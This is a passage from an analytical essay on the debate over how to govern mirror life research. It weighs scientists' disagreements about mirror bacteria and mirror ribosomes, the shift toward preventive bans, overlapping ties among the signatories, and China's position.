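Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, is the best-known sceptic. He expects mirror bacteria to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive badly, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. If he is right, they would die faster than they divided. He also objects to raising the alarm so early, and has compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime. He told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, although he would like the discussion to continue.

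The transistor is a poor comparison for mirror bacteria. It was enormously useful, and people could deal with cybercrime after it appeared, but the fear about mirror bacteria is that nobody could remove them once they were released. The comparison is a better argument against restricting the tools for making mirror molecules, because those tools may have many uses that nobody can foresee yet.

Some scientists also doubt that mirror life would evade the immune system. They point out that glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including in germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was also unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps that come before antibodies are made. The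 cells that detect invaders and trigger antibody production use receptors that depend on handedness, so the body might never start making antibodies against mirror life.

Experiments could settle part of this dispute without creating a mirror organism. For example, researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules and observe the response. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed questions that such experiments could answer. It has also simulated how existing antibiotics would act on mirror bacteria and found that few would be likely to work. But no safe experiment can show whether mirror bacteria would spread through soil and oceans.

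Esvelt thinks this uncertainty is a reason to stop, because no economic benefit is worth risking the whole future of humanity. His reasoning is persuasive for mirror bacteria, where the benefit is small, but applying it to every remote step that might help someone make them would rule out almost anything.

### The mirror ribosome

The disagreement about where to stop is sharpest over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome would build mirror proteins, which chemists now have to assemble by slower chemical methods. Adamala, among others, would stop before building one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward.

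Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, wants to go ahead with a mirror ribosome, which could produce useful drugs more efficiently. He sees a large gap between a molecular machine in a test tube and a living mirror organism, which he considers "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He would prefer general rules on the health risks of all synthetic molecules and organisms with unnatural components. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience opposes mirror ribosomes, but told Ireland that he could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step, though he did not say how anyone would enforce that condition.

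The 2024 article left this question open. It recommended keeping a whole mirror genome and a nearly complete set of mirror proteins out of reach, but did not name ribosomes. The American ban applies to organisms, so a mirror ribosome on its own appears to be allowed. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, by a RAND scientist in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues for a much wider margin. He reasons that people who want to cause a catastrophe could not make mirror organisms unless legitimate laboratories had done most of the work first, so the rules should stop those laboratories well short of making one, even if that prevents some useful research.

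Both sides have a reasonable case, and which is right depends mostly on how long the last steps would take, which nobody knows. If Adamala is right that they would be quick, a rule that applies only from the mirror organism onward would take effect too late.

### Assumptions that may be hardening

Since 2024, proposals on mirror life have moved further toward prevention and away from rules that adapt as evidence comes in. The original article opposed mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would be safe, and called for regular review of its proposed measures. By July 2026, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) were arguing in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that adaptive governance "provides little protection", because there are few reliable early signs and it might already be too late by the first successful experiment. The American footnote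 makes no exception for new evidence.

Prevention fits Collingridge's advice better than it may seem to, because people can reverse a decision not to build something, but perhaps not a decision to release it. However, getting some of the evidence that could justify lifting a ban would require making the organism. A ban could stay in place even if the danger were small, because nobody could test how large the danger is. That would do little harm while the ban covered only whole organisms, but it could do more if governments extended it to mirror ribosomes.

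Not everyone has accepted the case for prevention. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe says that many scientists and officials initially prefer self-regulation, and that many think it is too early for anything more. In her experience, they become less confident after working through scenarios of how things might go wrong.

The second assumption is that research on mirror molecules should stay free of new restrictions. Adamala and colleagues recommended none for mirror proteins and nucleic acids that are not used to create a mirror bacterium, and the Singapore organisers also want that research to continue. There are good medical reasons for this, since more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid and mirror molecules last longer in the body. But the exemption also suited people who helped to write it. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, co-founded a company that explores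 mirror proteins, according to BBC Science Focus. Without the exemption, fewer chemists would probably have signed.

Some of the same people were involved in several of the responses. James Smith, who signed the 2024 warning, runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises meetings on the subject. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which has also announced that it will not fund research leading to mirror microbes. Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, co-wrote RAND's strategy. Matthew Chang, also a signatory, led the Singapore scientists' appeal, according to Alto Adige's *Scienziati a Singapore chiedono lo stop alla creazione di 'vita speculare'*. The responses are therefore less independent of one another than they appear when listed. UNESCO's committee and the UN board have weaker ties to the group, although members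 of the group had briefed the United Nations in 2024.

The group is broader in some ways than the one that met at Asilomar, since it included ecologists and plant scientists from the start, and three of the 38 work in China. But it consists almost entirely of scientists and biosecurity specialists. The 2024 article invited the public to join the discussion, and RAND has since begun to advise governments on how to explain the danger. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends a government-led communication strategy that prepares for objections and misperceptions. That may help people understand the risk, but it is different from asking them what the rules should be.

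China's role in the rules is also uncertain. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to begin with Chinese scientists, share its assessments openly and promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. The policy released three days before their strategy forbids federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". It still allows international collaboration, but joint research that could build trust will be harder to fund. Zhu's laboratory is in China, and Chinese funders could support a mirror ribosome regardless of American rules.

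The exemption for mirror molecules may become hard to narrow. At present, a limit on mirror ribosomes would affect only a few laboratories. If companies come to depend on these ribosomes to make medicines, the same limit would threaten their products and the patients who use them. By then, biologists may know much better whether little work remains to make a mirror cell.
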